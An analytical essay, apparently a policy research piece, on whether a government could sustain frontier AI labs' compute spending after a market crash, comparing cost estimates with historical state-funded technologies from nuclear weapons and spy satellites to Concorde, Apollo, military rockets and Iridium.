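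The two labs have been growing faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI puts their combined share at 15–20% of operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and kept growing a third faster than the total, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production. A government couldn't sustain fourfold growth for long, but private investors probably couldn't either, so this limit shouldn't count against state funding alone.

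### Replacing the whole build-out

A state would pay the most if it replaced all private capital expenditure on AI. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the analyst firm TrendForce that nine cloud companies (Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu) will spend $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027. The 2027 figure is 1.4 times the amount in the Senate's defence bill.

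The last four are Chinese, so Washington would have no reason to replace their spending. Fitzgerald put 2026 spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion. If that also grew by 60%, it would reach about $1.2 trillion in 2027, though Fitzgerald expected around a trillion. Either way, replacing the American part alone would cost about as much as the Senate's whole defence bill, so Congress would have to double the bill or stop paying for the armed forces.

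Not all of this money goes on AI, and much of the AI compute has little to do with the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest ran systems such as recommendation systems, image generators and smaller language models. A government that cared only about the frontier could avoid funding most of these other uses. But chip makers spread the cost of each new design over all their customers, so if the other customers stopped buying, the state might have to pay more per chip or accept slower improvement in chips.

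### What a national project looked like in 2025

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) give the most detailed public estimate of a state-funded build-out. They base its budget on two precedents. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost 0.4% of US GDP at its peak, and NASA cost 0.8% at the peak of the Apollo moon programme. In mid-2025, those shares of GDP equalled $122 billion and $244 billion a year.

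They then asked how large a training run the bigger budget could pay for if the government spent it every year for three years. Their unit is the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, which provides about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second for each dollar of its price. The sum is:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The 0.8 is the share of the money spent on hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, with each year's dollar buying 30% more computing than the last. The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and the chips achieve 40% of their theoretical maximum. The final 2 accounts for the chips working twice as fast with less precise, 8-bit numbers. The result is nearly 6,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, at a total cost of $732 billion.

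Berg and Ho checked this by projecting Nvidia's sales. If one project gathered nearly all the AI chips that American companies were on course to own, it would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. Their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP lies between the two results.

They also calculated that the 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW) of electricity, more than New York City's average use. They thought this feasible because power companies already planned to add 8.8 GW of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use emergency powers to put the project first in the queue.

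The 7.4 GW is probably too low. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI had 1.9 GW of data-centre capacity for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At that ratio, 27 million would need 30 GW. If energy efficiency improved at the 40% a year that Berg and Ho assume, two more years would reduce this to about 15 GW, still twice their figure. They may have reduced their power estimate in line with the 40% utilisation, but a chip doing 40% of its maximum arithmetic still draws most of its full power. The planned gas plants could not supply 15 GW, so a government would do better to take over data centres that already have power.

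The bigger problem is that private spending has grown since July 2025, when $244 billion a year looked like an extraordinary national effort. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion. At that rate, an Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion would cover about three and a half months of their construction. Using the GDP implied by the Senate committee's figures raises that budget only to about $267 billion.

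Berg and Ho also acknowledged that their budget was about what American companies were already on course to spend on Nvidia's chips. Much of the gain therefore came from pooling everyone's chips in one project, which they thought would give the largest developer four or five times as much compute even if the total did not grow. That works only while private buyers are still paying for chips that the government can borrow or seize. If the four companies stopped building and the government spent $244 billion a year instead, total spending would fall by two-thirds.

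### How long could a fixed budget keep pace?

Suppose that keeping up costs C dollars a year, that the cost grows by a factor g each year, and that the government will not pay more than B dollars a year. After t years the cost is C × gᵗ. Setting this equal to B gives the time until the money falls short:

t = ln(B/C) / ln(g)

For example, a cost of $50 billion that doubles every year reaches $250 billion in 2.3 years. The table uses the labs' current compute bills and growth rates, plus a slower case in which OpenAI's bill doubles each year.

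| Most the state will pay per year | Anthropic: $40 billion, growing 4× | OpenAI: $50 billion, growing 3× | OpenAI: $50 billion, growing 2× |
|---|---|---|---|
| $122 billion (Manhattan Project's share of GDP) | 0.8 years | 0.8 years | 1.3 years |
| $244 billion (Apollo's share of GDP) | 1.3 years | 1.4 years | 2.3 years |
| $1,073 billion (Senate defence bill) | 2.4 years | 2.8 years | 4.4 years |

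Even the entire defence budget would keep Anthropic's compute growing at its present rate for less than two and a half years. The time covered rises only with the logarithm of the budget, so at fourfold annual growth, doubling the budget adds six months. Development makes up 60% of the cost, and paying only for that would add a little over four months.

Slower growth in OpenAI's bill makes much more difference. An Apollo-sized budget lasts about ten months longer if the bill doubles each year than if it triples, and the gap is wider for bigger budgets.

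Delays in state funding would be expensive. The Senate Appropriations Committee complains that the Defense Department had committed only half of an earlier one-time package almost a year after Congress passed it. At its current growth rate, Anthropic's compute bill would quadruple in a year.

### What a crash would do to the price

All these prices come from a boom, but a government would be stepping in after a crash, when compute would be cheaper. Epoch AI reports that hourly rents for AI chips rose about 30% in early 2026, and reversing that rise would cut them by nearly a quarter. The premium Rijo reports on Anthropic's $5.0 billion of short-term compute would also disappear if half the industry were trying to get rid of chips. Companies that own data centres would be cheaper to buy too. EconoTimes cites a Reuters report that shares in three of them, CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, fell more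 than 30% in October 2026 alone.

But a rescuer might not get these lower prices, because many of the labs' contracts fix the price for years. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic obtained more than 1 GW of Google's chips. A company created for the deal borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The buildings are financed separately, with $15.2 billion of debt for 1.43 GW. Chips and buildings together come to roughly $45 billion per gigawatt. If the state rescued Anthropic and honoured the leases, it would be paying 2026 prices into the next decade.

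A state could get a better price by letting the lab default, but then it would have to compete for the chips. Broadcom, which supplies them, can take over the lease or arrange a sale. After a sale, Broadcom covers most of what the senior lenders are still owed, and the holders of $4.5 billion of unprotected debt are repaid last. At one of the data centres, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease. The chips would probably survive a default, but Google might already have them by the time a government tried to buy them.

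Other contracts are easier to leave. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity under an agreement that runs until May 2029, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). Either side can end it on 90 days' notice, so a new owner could renegotiate within a few months, but SpaceX could also withdraw its chips.

Cheap chips would help far more with preservation than with continued growth. By the same formula, a 90% discount would extend fourfold annual growth by only 1.7 years. Old chips also become poor value quickly. If new chips offer 30% more computing per dollar each year, a two-year-old chip is better value than a new one only below about 59% of its original price, and a four-year-old chip only below about 35%. Electricity makes old chips even worse value, because at Berg and Ho's rate of improvement a four-year-old chip uses nearly four times as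 much power as a new one for the same work.

The same improvement makes it cheaper each year to maintain a fixed amount of computing power. If chips last four years, replacing those in one gigawatt of Anthropic's capacity costs around $8.6 billion a year at today's prices. Three years later, the same computing power would cost less than half as much to replace. The cost of running existing models may fall even faster. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

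Compute would also keep growing for a time after a government reached its spending limit, because most of the world's AI chips are new. Suppose that spending has doubled every year up to a crash, that chips last four years, and that a dollar buys 30% more computing each year. If the state then held spending at its peak, the stock of compute would still grow by 78% in the first year, 54% in the second, 41% in the third and 30% a year after that. If the state could afford only a third of the peak, which is roughly how an Apollo-sized budget compares with the four American companies' spending, the stock would grow by 24%, 21% and 15%, then shrink slightly in the fourth year as the last of the boom's chips wore out. These figures assume that somebody keeps all the old chips running and that chip makers keep improving their designs after losing most of their customers.

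## When has a state carried a technology that markets would not fund?

Even if a state could afford to be frontier AI's only customer, the technology might not keep improving. The best evidence comes from several past technologies that governments paid for when there were no private buyers. Some of them improved enormously.

Comparing such a case with AI requires knowing who paid, what share of national resources it took, how long the support lasted, what sustained or ended it, and how capability changed by some measurable standard. The measurable standard matters because a large budget does not show that capability improved. Who paid matters because some technologies that people credit to the military had many commercial customers within a few years.

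### Nuclear weapons and missiles

The Manhattan Project had one customer, the US government. It had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, or roughly 0.6% of what the country spent on the war. The Congressional Research Service (2009) puts its peak year at 1% of federal spending and agrees with Berg and Ho about its share of GDP. (It gives the Apollo programme only half the share that Berg and Ho used, because theirs was for the whole of NASA.)

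Little of the Manhattan Project's money went to research in the ordinary sense. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, received 4%, and other research and development received another 4%. The sites at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington state, which mostly existed to produce enriched uranium and plutonium, received 84%. Nobody knew which method of enriching uranium would work at scale, so the Army built plants for three at once. A private company would have had trouble justifying that to its shareholders, since two of the plants cost about half a billion dollars each.

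Most of the legislators who approved money for the Manhattan Project did not know what it was for. Officials at first used funds that Congress had voted for the Army's engineers. In 1944 they obtained $800 million through a spending bill, under the heading "expediting production", and only seven or eight members of Congress knew, the reporter Catie Edmondson explains in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. By February 1945 the secret was becoming hard to keep. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Under Secretary of War Patterson (1945) reported "growing restlessness and impatience" among members, who had noticed a mysterious project with 120,000 workers. One congressman threatened to demand an investigation, and Patterson proposed to satisfy him with a rough cost breakdown for land, housing and roads. The secrecy lasted until the bomb was ready, but the country was at war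 and the project took only a few years.

The US government kept funding nuclear weapons for half a century after the war. *The Hidden Costs of Our Nuclear Arsenal* (Schwartz, 1998) reports that the US spent nearly $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons and related programmes from 1940 to 1996, in 1996 dollars, or about $98 billion a year. The figure comes from *Atomic Audit*, a four-year study that Schwartz directed. *Nuclear Reckoning*, a review of the study in Issues in Science and Technology, puts this at roughly 29% of all US military spending. Schwartz thinks the total is too low, because the government never kept full accounts. His largest assumption was that nuclear weapons accounted for 15% of the cost of ordinary forces, and raising that to 20% would add $400 billion.

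The best yield-to-weight ratio of these weapons, meaning the explosive energy released per kilogram of bomb, improved more than a thousandfold in about fifteen years, with no civilian buyer. Wellerstein (2013), in *Kilotons per kilogram*, calculates a ratio of 0.003 kilotons per kilogram for the Hiroshima bomb. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.) The Nagasaki bomb got energy out of a much larger fraction of its nuclear material, but its ratio was only 0.004 because it needed 2,400 kg of conventional explosives to squeeze the plutonium. A few hydrogen bombs, which add the energy of nuclear fusion, came close to 6 kilotons per kilogram, which the weapon designer Theodore Taylor described in 1987 as about the practical limit. The most efficient American one, the 25-megaton Mk-41, entered service in the early 1960s.

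After that the military mostly stopped asking for a higher yield-to-weight ratio. The W76, a later submarine warhead, yields 100 kilotons and weighs 164 kg. That is about 180 times as much yield per kilogram as the Hiroshima bomb, but only a tenth of the record. Planners had found that accuracy mattered more than explosive power. The distance at which a blast produces a given pressure grows only with the cube root of the yield, so against a hardened target, halving a warhead's miss distance does as much as multiplying its yield by eight.

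US missiles became almost ninety times more accurate between Atlas, the first US intercontinental missile, and Trident II, the current submarine missile. The specification for Atlas required half of all warheads to land within five miles of the target, according to FORCE's *How one man’s vision and determination led to unexpected breakthrough*. For Trident II, NTI's *Design Characteristics of United States Missiles* (2013) gives 91 metres. This compares a requirement with a reported performance, so it overstates the gain if Atlas beat its requirement. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimate that a warhead from a US submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. Some of that gain came from Trident II, which the Navy was already developing before the Cold War ended. Better computers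 probably contributed too, and by then commercial customers were paying for most of the progress in computing.

Nuclear weapons are the strongest historical case of a technology progressing without commercial returns. One buyer paid for decades and got large, measurable improvements that had no commercial market. But only a small part of the money went to improving warheads. By Schwartz's figures, research, development and testing averaged $3.6 billion a year during the Cold War, under 4% of average annual spending on nuclear weapons. He found that 86% of all the spending went to delivering and controlling the weapons, which meant buying and operating many bombers, missiles and submarines.

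Preserving nuclear weapons was no cheaper than improving them. The US stopped testing in 1992, and by 1998 the Energy Department was proposing to spend at least $4.5 billion a year to maintain the stockpile without tests or large-scale production of new warheads. That was more than the Cold War average, though the department disputed the comparison. A trained AI model is easier to preserve because it is a file and doesn't age as a warhead does. Keeping it running mainly means replacing chips.

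### Reconnaissance satellites

Corona, the first American spy satellite programme, photographed the Soviet Union and dropped the film to Earth in capsules, which aircraft caught in mid-air. President Eisenhower approved it in February 1958. NRO's *CORONA*, an official history from the agency that runs US spy satellites, counts twelve failed missions before a thirteenth that worked but carried no film. The first full success came in August 1960. That flight brought back more film than all previous U-2 spy plane flights combined, and it covered 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory.

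Few private investors would have waited through Corona's twelve failures. The government had a strong reason to, because the Soviets had shot down a U-2 that May and there was no other good way to look inside the country. Once the system worked, its pictures soon showed that the Soviets had far fewer strategic missiles than American officials had feared.

Officials had meant Corona as a stopgap, but they flew 145 missions over almost twelve years. The earliest pictures showed objects about 40 feet across. The last camera could resolve objects 5 to 7 feet across, though *Corona Comes in From the Cold*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives 6 to 10 feet. The same article reports that the film load grew from 10 pounds to 80. By the end, a single mission covered about 11 million square miles (8.4 million square nautical miles), nearly seven times as much as the first successful flight.

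Because these two gains multiply, a satellite that covers seven times the area and resolves details four to eight times smaller in each direction records roughly one hundred to four hundred times as many separate patches of ground. Corona's successor, Hexagon, improved the resolution further, to 1 to 3 feet, according to Space from Space's *Satellite Reconnaissance During the Cold War*. The government launched twenty Hexagons between 1971 and 1986. It had planned about three a year but cut this to one as the satellites began to last longer. Comparable pictures did not go on commercial sale until the end of the 1990s, so for about forty years the state alone had paid for progress.

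Corona was a much smaller commitment than the nuclear arsenal, but in some ways it is more encouraging for the idea that states could sustain AI. The buyer tolerated early failures and kept paying after Corona had served its purpose as a stopgap, and each generation was clearly better than the last. However, the officials who bought the pictures could see for themselves whether they were getting sharper, and improving them did not require buying several times as many rockets every year.

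### Integrated circuits

An integrated circuit puts many transistors on one piece of silicon. Texas Instruments and Fairchild invented it in 1958–59, largely without government direction. The early chips were too expensive for most commercial products. According to American Affairs, the Defense Department and NASA were almost the only customers in the first four years of production.

The researcher Anna Slomovic, quoted in FedTech (2018), credits two decisions with moving integrated circuits into large-scale production. In 1962 NASA announced that the prototype guidance computer for the Apollo moon missions would use Fairchild's circuits. Soon afterwards the Air Force chose integrated circuits for the guidance system of Minuteman II, a nuclear missile. Texas Instruments won a contract that autumn to supply 13 custom circuits for the missile, according to the Computer History Museum. Both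 buyers took a risk on a new technology because they needed small, light and reliable computers and were willing to pay for them.

The government's share of purchases then fell quickly. FAB's *The Pentagon's Chip* puts it at nearly 100% in 1962, 72% in 1965 and 42% in 1972. A post in the forum thread *Elon Musk's Martian Fantasy* has the same figures for 1962 and 1965 and gives 85% for both 1963 and 1964, though the 1963 figure looks like a slip. Bown and Wang (2024) estimate that military and space programmes took only about half of US production in the early period. Their figure may be lower because output was growing so fast that an average over several years would mostly reflect the later ones.

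Accounts also differ on whether Apollo or Minuteman mattered more. FedTech reports that NASA was buying 60% of American integrated circuits by the mid-1960s, but the Computer History Museum reports that Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest single consumer by 1965. Both can't be true of the same year, so the 60% figure probably comes from a year before Minuteman production expanded.

Prices fell as volumes rose. A single Minuteman flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit, cost around $55 in 1962, according to FAB. By 1969, basic chips cost $1.58 and were more capable and reliable than the 1963 version, according to the forum post. At face value, that is a fall of 97%, or about 40% a year. But the Minuteman chip was a custom part and a different product from the 1969 chips, so the fall for comparable chips was probably somewhat smaller.

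The large, steady orders helped bring down prices by giving manufacturers the practice and money to raise the fraction of chips that worked. Most chips failed early on, and a factory spends roughly the same amount processing a wafer of silicon however many of its chips work. As the working fraction rose, the cost of each good chip fell. Once chips were cheap enough for computers and calculators, many commercial customers began buying them.

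Commercial buyers arrived within about three years. According to the forum post, the industry made twenty times as many chips in 1965 as in 1962. If commercial buyers took 28% of the 1965 volume, they bought more than five times as many chips as the whole industry had made in 1962. Government purchases were still rising, even as the government's share of the total shrank.

Military and space programmes paid for early chips while they were too expensive for anyone else, and private customers then paid for most of the progress of the next half-century. Decoupling that progress from commercial returns would have meant the government paying for every later generation as well, and nobody knows how far chips would have got on missile orders alone. It is also hard to say how much the early government spending mattered, because Texas Instruments and Fairchild might have found commercial buyers anyway,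 some years later.

The same argument might apply to AI in a slump. Customers already pay for AI, so a government could reasonably expect private investment to return, and might support the labs for the two or three years until it did. That would be a better deal than a permanent subsidy, but the size of the industry would make it difficult. In 1962 the US government could buy nearly every integrated circuit made in the country because there were very few of them. It would be stepping into frontier AI after the boom, when the labs' compute already costs tens of billions of dollars a year.

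### German synthetic petrol

The German synthetic petrol industry is closer to what a rescue of the AI labs might look like, because the company had already put its own money into a commercial venture that lost money. In 1927 the chemical company IG Farben began producing petrol from brown coal at Leuna, in central Germany, by hydrogenation, which reacts coal with hydrogen at high temperature and pressure to form liquid fuel. IG expected oil to become scarce, but new American oilfields and then the Depression pushed the price of petrol far below IG's costs. The company lost heavily, and its managers debated whether to close the operation. Duties on imported petrol helped to keep it open.

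The Nazi government wanted fuel that an enemy could not cut off, and in December 1933 it signed a contract with IG. The company agreed to expand Leuna's capacity to 350,000 tonnes a year by the end of 1935. In return, the state guaranteed a price of 18.5 pfennigs a litre for about ten years, more than three times the world price. The guaranteed price covered IG's production costs, including depreciation, and a 5% return on its capital. For each litre sold, the state owed IG:

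guaranteed price − market price

If the market price rose above the guaranteed one, IG owed the state the difference. The contract therefore removed most of the commercial risk without requiring the state to own the plant or, necessarily, to spend very much. At full output, the gap between the guaranteed price and the world price was very roughly 60 million reichsmarks a year, or about 0.1% of German national income. Motorists paid much of that cost, because import duties kept German petrol prices well above the world level.

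The policy worked, measured by volume. The government backed many more plants in the later 1930s, and by early 1944 synthetic fuel supplied more than half of Germany's oil and over nine-tenths of its aviation petrol. Allied bombers wrecked the plants, starting that May. After the war, crude oil was so cheap that West Germany had little reason to make petrol from coal again.

The German state mostly bought more of the same product. Engineers improved the process, but the product never competed with imported oil on cost, and the government did not need it to. A similar contract for AI might guarantee a lab a fixed price for running its models. That would keep the lab in business and its data centres in use, but the lab would have no particular reason to develop a better model unless the contract required one.

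### Which of these conditions hold for frontier AI?

Nuclear missiles and spy satellites kept improving for decades. In both cases the state had a rival that made it dangerous to stop improving, the buyer could check whether performance had improved, and the cost was bearable. But those conditions don't guarantee success. Schwartz also describes state programmes that had the same rival and generous budgets and still failed. The US had spent about $107 billion on missile defence by 1998 without getting close to a workable shield, and more than $7 billion on a nuclear-powered aircraft that never came close to working. The failed missile defence tests were easy to check, but the government kept funding the work.

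The US and China are rivals in frontier AI, and rivalry can keep a state spending even when the fear behind it is mistaken. Schwartz points out that the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the 1950s were both in America's favour, yet alarm over them led the US to build still more. So strategic demand for AI could outlast any real danger of falling behind.

But the money may not go towards better technology. The American nuclear stockpile grew from about 1,400 bombs in 1953 to more than 24,000 in 1961, though in 1957 the head of the Navy thought the equivalent of 720 warheads on invulnerable submarines would be enough to deter the Soviet Union. A government that feared a rival's AI could similarly run many more copies of the models it already had. That would increase spending on inference but do little to advance AI capabilities.

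Performance is harder to check in AI than in missiles, where instruments can measure how far a test warhead lands from its target. The closest equivalent in AI is cyber operations, where a model either breaks into a test system or fails to. Even there, the practical gain can be hard to establish, as it was with Mythos. For intelligence analysis or military planning, it might take years to learn whether a new model had led to better decisions. The labs get much faster feedback from paying customers, who can switch to a rival's model within weeks if it does their work better. A state that became the main buyer would lose much of that feedback and would have to rely more on formal tests, which a lab can train its models to pass.

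The comparison is weakest on cost. A state could afford a frontier lab at its present cost, but in the historical cases states did not face costs that multiplied every year. Better cameras and more film improved Corona's pictures while the program launched about one satellite a month. Chips became cheaper as they improved. Warhead research stayed a small part of the nuclear budget. By contrast, much of the rapid growth in AI labs' compute spending has gone into making the next model better.

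The thousandfold gain in yield-to-weight came mainly from a new design that used fusion, not from adding more uranium to the Hiroshima bomb. Similarly, a state that kept its AI spending constant would need better training methods that researchers could find with roughly the computing power they already had.

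## When did state demand preserve a technology but not improve it?

Governments have also paid for technologies that then stopped improving. Public money kept supersonic jets, American military rockets and the Iridium satellite phone network going while progress slowed, and the Apollo Moon programme ended. The tests used for missiles and spy satellites apply to these cases too.

### Supersonic flight

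Military demand made aircraft much faster until the mid-1960s, but the official speed record has risen only slightly since. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds that the record rose by an average of 16 mph a year until 1956 and by 129 mph a year from then until 1965. By the mid-1960s, the YF-12A, a US Air Force prototype, had reached 2,070 mph. The SR-71, a spy plane of nearly the same design, raised the record to 2,193 mph on 28 July 1976, so the gain over those eleven years was about the same as the average gain in one year between 1956 and 1965. Mercer's *SR-71 Blackbird* lists this among the records that still stand.

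The US government could have paid for faster aircraft, but officials valued other things more. Invention & Technology's *The Closing of the Aviation Frontier* describes how the White House in 1959 cut the B-70, a bomber designed to fly at Mach 3 (three times the speed of sound), from a fleet of 62 to a prototype. Missiles were taking over the bombers' job and competing for the same budget. A year later, the Soviets shot down a U-2 that flew about as high as the B-70 would have. The Air Force also wanted 93 fighters based on the YF-12A, and Congress repeatedly voted money for them. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara refused to spend it because he thought slower, cheaper fighters could handle the Soviet threat. By early 1970, workers had cut up the tools for building the aircraft, which were sold for scrap.

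Air forces still fly supersonic jets, but most stay below Mach 2.5. Designers turned to improving their agility, electronics, weapon capacity and, later, stealth. State-funded AI might similarly become more secure or more predictable without becoming much more capable.

Civil supersonic flight had less to do with strategic demand, because governments mostly wanted exports and prestige. The US planned to put up $1.3 billion for two prototype supersonic airliners, and Boeing would repay the money through a royalty on each sale. Senator William Proxmire argued that if the loan was such a good investment, Boeing should borrow from a bank. The Senate still approved the funding by 58 to 22 in 1969. Environmental groups then campaigned against the noise and pollution, and in March 1971 the House voted the project down by 215 to 204.

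Britain and France went further and built Concorde, which flew at about Mach 2. According to Hansard (2003), the record of the British parliament, the British government spent £1,358 million on it between 1956 and 1987 and got back £296 million, or 22%. The spending averaged about £44 million a year, a small fraction of 1% of national income. A minister reported in Hansard (1981) that the manufacturers' development costs in the two countries came to £1,126 million.

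A treaty with no exit clause kept Concorde going, because Britain could have owed France a great deal of money if it had withdrawn. After oil prices rose in 1973, every airline with an option to buy Concorde dropped out, and the two governments authorised a small production run for their own national airlines, according to the London Review of Books' *Love that Bird*. A British committee had estimated in 1959 that there might be a market for 150 to 500 supersonic airliners, but only 14 Concordes entered airline service. They flew until 2003 at much the same speed as when they started, and neither government paid for a successor.

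### Apollo

Apollo was a much larger commitment. It had one customer and a clear strategic purpose, since President Kennedy wanted to beat the Soviet Union. *Appendix H*, a table of NASA funding, lists $160 million for Apollo in fiscal year 1962, $2.61 billion in 1965 and $2.97 billion in 1966. The budget grew about sixteenfold in three years and then by only 13% in the fourth. This shows that a state can increase spending as fast as a booming industry, at least for a short time. But Apollo started from almost nothing. Anthropic's compute already costs about $40 billion a year, and a sixteenfold rise would take it to $640 billion.

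Apollo cost roughly $42 billion a year in today's money at its peak, according to *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026). That is close to Anthropic's current compute bill, but Apollo's share of the economy was about three times what $42 billion would be now.

Apollo spending peaked in 1966 and had fallen by about a third by fiscal year 1969, which ended three weeks before the first Moon landing. Part of this decline was normal. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* explains that costs on such projects usually peak early and fall as the work moves from development to production and operations. Spending on engine development, for instance, fell from $166 million in 1965 to $19 million in 1968.

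But NASA had no successor of similar size to develop next. According to NASA, its administrator, James Webb, refused on 1 August 1968 to pay for parts with long delivery times for any Saturn V Moon rocket beyond the original 15. No astronaut had yet flown on one. In 1973, after six Moon landings, NASA told Congress that Apollo had met its objectives and that "FY 1974 funding is not required".

After Apollo, the US government did not even preserve its ability to land people on the Moon, because it had already achieved the result it was paying for. NASA's share of federal spending peaked at about 4.4% in 1966, according to Kiplinger's *Why We Think NASA’s Budget Is Huge (When It’s Really Tiny)*. The Planetary Society's *NASA Budget* gives 0.36% for 2026 and attributes the cuts after Apollo to the loss of political support once the US had won the race. Nobody has landed on the Moon since December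 1972. Artemis, the programme to return, has received about $6 billion a year on average since 2017. As of October 2026, NASA was aiming to land in 2028, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*.

### Military rockets

American military rockets are a closer parallel to what AI might face, because a commercial market fell short and the Pentagon had to cover the difference. In 1995 the Pentagon started the Evolved Expendable Launch Vehicle programme to get cheaper rockets for its satellites. It planned to choose one supplier, but in November 1997 it decided to keep two, Boeing and Lockheed Martin, because forecasts showed enough commercial launches to support both, according to Chaplain's (2014) Senate testimony, *Evolved Expendable Launch Vehicle*. The companies offered the government low prices because they expected to spread their fixed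 costs over many private customers.

Fewer of those customers arrived than expected. GAO's *Defense Space Activities* (2004), from the office that audits federal spending for Congress, reports that the programme's expected cost rose by $13.3 billion from a baseline of $18.8 billion. Higher launch prices, caused by the shortfall in commercial customers, accounted for $7.8 billion of the increase. Heavier satellites and wrong assumptions about inflation accounted for much of the rest. The programme office still expected launches to cost about half as much as on the older rockets, but GAO could not verify that.

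From 2005 the Pentagon accepted that it was the main customer and gave each company two contracts, one for rockets and one for "capability", which meant the running costs of launch pads and factories, engineering support and administrative salaries. In December 2006 the companies merged their launch businesses into United Launch Alliance (ULA). The Federal Trade Commission had initially opposed the merger because it would probably reduce competition, but the Pentagon wanted to keep both types of rocket in case one failed.

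The Pentagon got the reliability it wanted, and Chaplain credits ULA with contributing to unparalleled mission success. But by 2010 officials were predicting that costs would rise at an unsustainable rate, and total programme costs eventually rose by about 96% from the first baseline, according to a GAO finding quoted in SpacePolicyOnline's *EELV Not a Good Example of DOD Adopting Commercial Practices*. In 2014 the Pentagon expected to spend $9.5 billion on the rockets over five years. This was only about 0.3% of its budget, so the cost put little pressure on anyone to develop something better.

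The capability payments also made it harder for new companies to compete. Chaplain warned that if the Pentagon kept the same arrangement when it opened some launches to competition, ULA could bid only the extra cost of each additional launch, because the government was already paying for its pads and staff. A newcomer would have to include those costs in its price. The Air Force chose ordinary commercial contracts for the first competitive launches, and GAO found that these contracts encouraged competition but gave the government less information about costs.

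The most important newcomer was SpaceX, which had developed its Falcon 9 with help from NASA and sold launches to private satellite operators as well as the government. It began reusing its rockets' first stages in 2017, and by 2025 it was flying nearly all of the larger national security launches. Competition was probably not the only cause of this improvement, because the market also recovered. GAO's *National Security Space Launch* (2025) notes that commercial and military activity in space had grown considerably over the previous decade. Still, the Pentagon had kept the older rockets available for years without getting a reusable one, and the improvement came from a company with several kinds of customer.

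### Iridium

Iridium was a network of 66 satellites that let people make phone calls from anywhere on Earth. Its backers, led by Motorola, spent about $5 billion on it, and service began in late 1998, with calls costing $4 to $8 a minute. By the summer of 1999 it had 55,000 customers, too few to cover the interest on its debt, according to a business-school case from NYU Stern. The company filed for bankruptcy that August.

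In April 1999 the Defense Department awarded Motorola a $219 million contract for Iridium phones, pagers and airtime, as Nextgov's *DOD out millions with Iridium* (2000) reports. The contract did not save Iridium, which stopped commercial service in March 2000. The department lost most of its investment, and Motorola prepared to bring the satellites down to burn up in the atmosphere.

In December 2000, a group led by Dan Colussy, a former president of the airline Pan Am, rescued Iridium by buying it for $25 million, half a percent of what it had cost. (FlightGlobal gives the price as $6.5 million, which may be only the cash part.) According to the Clinton Library, the Pentagon wanted to keep the network because no other system in low orbit covered the whole globe. Officials also worried that falling satellites could cause "widespread anxiety", Good Morning America's *Pentagon Moves to Keep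 Iridium Satellites Aloft* (2000) reported. The Pentagon agreed to pay $72 million for two years of unlimited airtime for 20,000 users, with options that could bring the total to $252 million by the end of 2007, according to Spaceflight Now's *U.S. military buys airtime on Iridium satellite system* (2000).

Demand had hardly changed. FlightGlobal reported that with the Pentagon's support, the new company needed only 40,000 more subscribers to break even. Together with the 20,000 government users, that makes 60,000, barely more than the old company had when it failed. The difference was the debt. The old company's revenue had to cover its running costs and the cost of building the network:

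revenue ≥ running costs + payments on $5 billion

The new owners had paid only $25 million, so their revenue had to cover little more than the running costs. According to Air & Space Magazine's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Iridium*, keeping the network made no sense as a $5 billion investment but might make sense at $25 million.

The Pentagon's $36 million a year was enough to keep the existing satellites flying but not to replace them. A new network that cost the same $5 billion and lasted ten years would have worked out to $500 million a year, about fourteen times what the Pentagon was paying. Iridium launched a new generation of satellites between 2017 and 2019, but by then it had hundreds of thousands of paying subscribers.

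A state could rescue a trained AI model in much the same way, since the money spent on training it is gone whatever happens to the lab. A defence contract signed before bankruptcy, like the one in April 1999, could be used up by the lab's existing commitments, but the same contract signed after bankruptcy might keep the models running for years. The hardware would probably not be as cheap as Iridium's satellites, because many companies could use a failed lab's chips, while nobody else had much use for a failed satellite phone network. The state would still have to pay as much as anyone else to train the next model.

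### Why did some state-funded technologies keep improving?

The Soviet Union was a rival in bombers and Moon landings as well as in missiles and spy satellites, so rivalry alone does not explain the difference. The Moon race had a fixed goal, and better air defences made extra speed and altitude less useful to a bomber. But planners could always use a more accurate missile or a sharper satellite photograph, so they kept ordering them.

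It also mattered whether the government was buying a better product or more of the existing one. Corona's officials paid for new cameras and then for a new satellite. The Pentagon's capability contracts with ULA paid for launch pads and salaries, and its Iridium contract paid for phone calls. Both Pentagon purchases were sensible, but neither required the supplier to develop anything better. Most of the AI that the Pentagon buys today, such as chatbot access through GenAI.mil, resembles the Iridium contract. A contract to keep a struggling lab's staff and data centres available would resemble the ULA contracts, and could make it harder for a new lab with better methods to compete.

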